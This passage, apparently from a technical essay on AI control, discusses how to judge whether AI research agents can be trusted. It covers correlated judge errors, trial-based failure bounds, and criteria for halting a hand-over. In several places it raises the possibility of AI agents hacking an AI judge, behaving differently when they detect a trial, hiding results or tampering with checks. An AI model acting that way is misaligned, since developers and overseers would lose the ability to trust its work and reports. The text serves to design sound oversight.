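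Correlation between trials weakens the result further. By a rough estimate from Kohli's formula for votes, an average correlation of only 0.01 makes 300 trials equivalent to about 75 independent ones, which raises the limit from 1% to 4%. Running 30,000 trials would lower it only to about 3%, because at this correlation no number of trials is equivalent to more than 100 independent ones. Correlations can be much higher in practice. In the debate sessions that Rahman and colleagues analysed, people judged about nine debates each, and one person's verdicts will tend to resemble one another.

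Errors are even more strongly correlated when the same model judges repeatedly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated votes by the same Qwen judge on one benchmark. At a correlation of 0.95, ten votes give about as much information as 1.05 independent votes. Buhl and colleagues plan to accept a report only if it passes several debates in a row. If the same judge decides all of them and misses a flaw once, it will probably miss it every time.

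The limit also applies only to the kind of task in the trials. Suppose 300 trials without a failure support a 1% limit on the failure rate, but one in ten of the agent's real tasks is of a kind the trials didn't include. The trials give no evidence about those tasks, so the agent might fail on all of them, and the overall limit rises to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. The problem is worse if the model can tell a trial from real work, because its behaviour in trials may then be weak evidence of how it behaves on any real task.

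### What each observation would show

| Observation | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The judge approves most reports | The reports satisfy this judge | Whether they are right |
| Benchmark scores improve | The model does better on what the benchmarks measure | Whether they measure alignment |
| AI reviewers agree unanimously | The verdict is somewhat more likely to be right | Errors the reviewers share |
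| The judge stays accurate on hidden questions during training | The policy is not hacking the judge on such questions | Hacking on questions without answers |
| The judge accepts true critiques and rejects false ones | The judge does more than copy the critic | More persuasive critics and harder errors |
| Non-experts using the protocol reach the experts' verdicts | The protocol bridges that gap in expertise | Wider gaps, and mistakes the experts share |
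| A model predicts research results from after its cutoff | It has some research judgement, if no newer text reached it | Whether it understands what the results mean |
| Reviewers find most planted errors and raise few false alarms | They can detect those kinds of error | Real errors of other kinds, especially omissions |
| 300 independent trials contain no failures | The failure rate is probably below 1% on such tasks, if the checks catch every failure | Rarer failures and new kinds of task |

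### Results that should stop a hand-over

Some results should keep a developer from handing over research, or make it take back what it has already handed over. The clearest is when the judge's accuracy on hidden questions falls while its approval rate rises. The developer should then stop that training run, return to a version from before the decline, and use another method to recheck the research that later versions produced.

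A judge that accepts false critiques about as often as true ones should not decide whether research is sound. A developer also should not rely on a protocol if non-experts who use it approve as many flawed reports as non-experts who don't.

If reviewers consistently miss some type of planted error, the agents could still continue with work where that error would do little harm. But people should not base a safety assessment on research that the error could invalidate, or on an assumption that nobody has tested.

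A single honest mistake in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, which may still be acceptable for low-stakes work. Finding that an agent deliberately hid a result or tampered with a check is much more serious, because it casts doubt on the trials that looked clean.

The developer should also set the pass mark in advance and limit the number of attempts. Suppose a working system has an 80% chance of passing a test and a failing one has a 10% chance, as in the earlier example. If the developer allows up to ten attempts, with small changes between them, and the attempts are independent, a failing system has a 65% chance of passing at least once. A working one is almost certain to pass, so the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 1.5.
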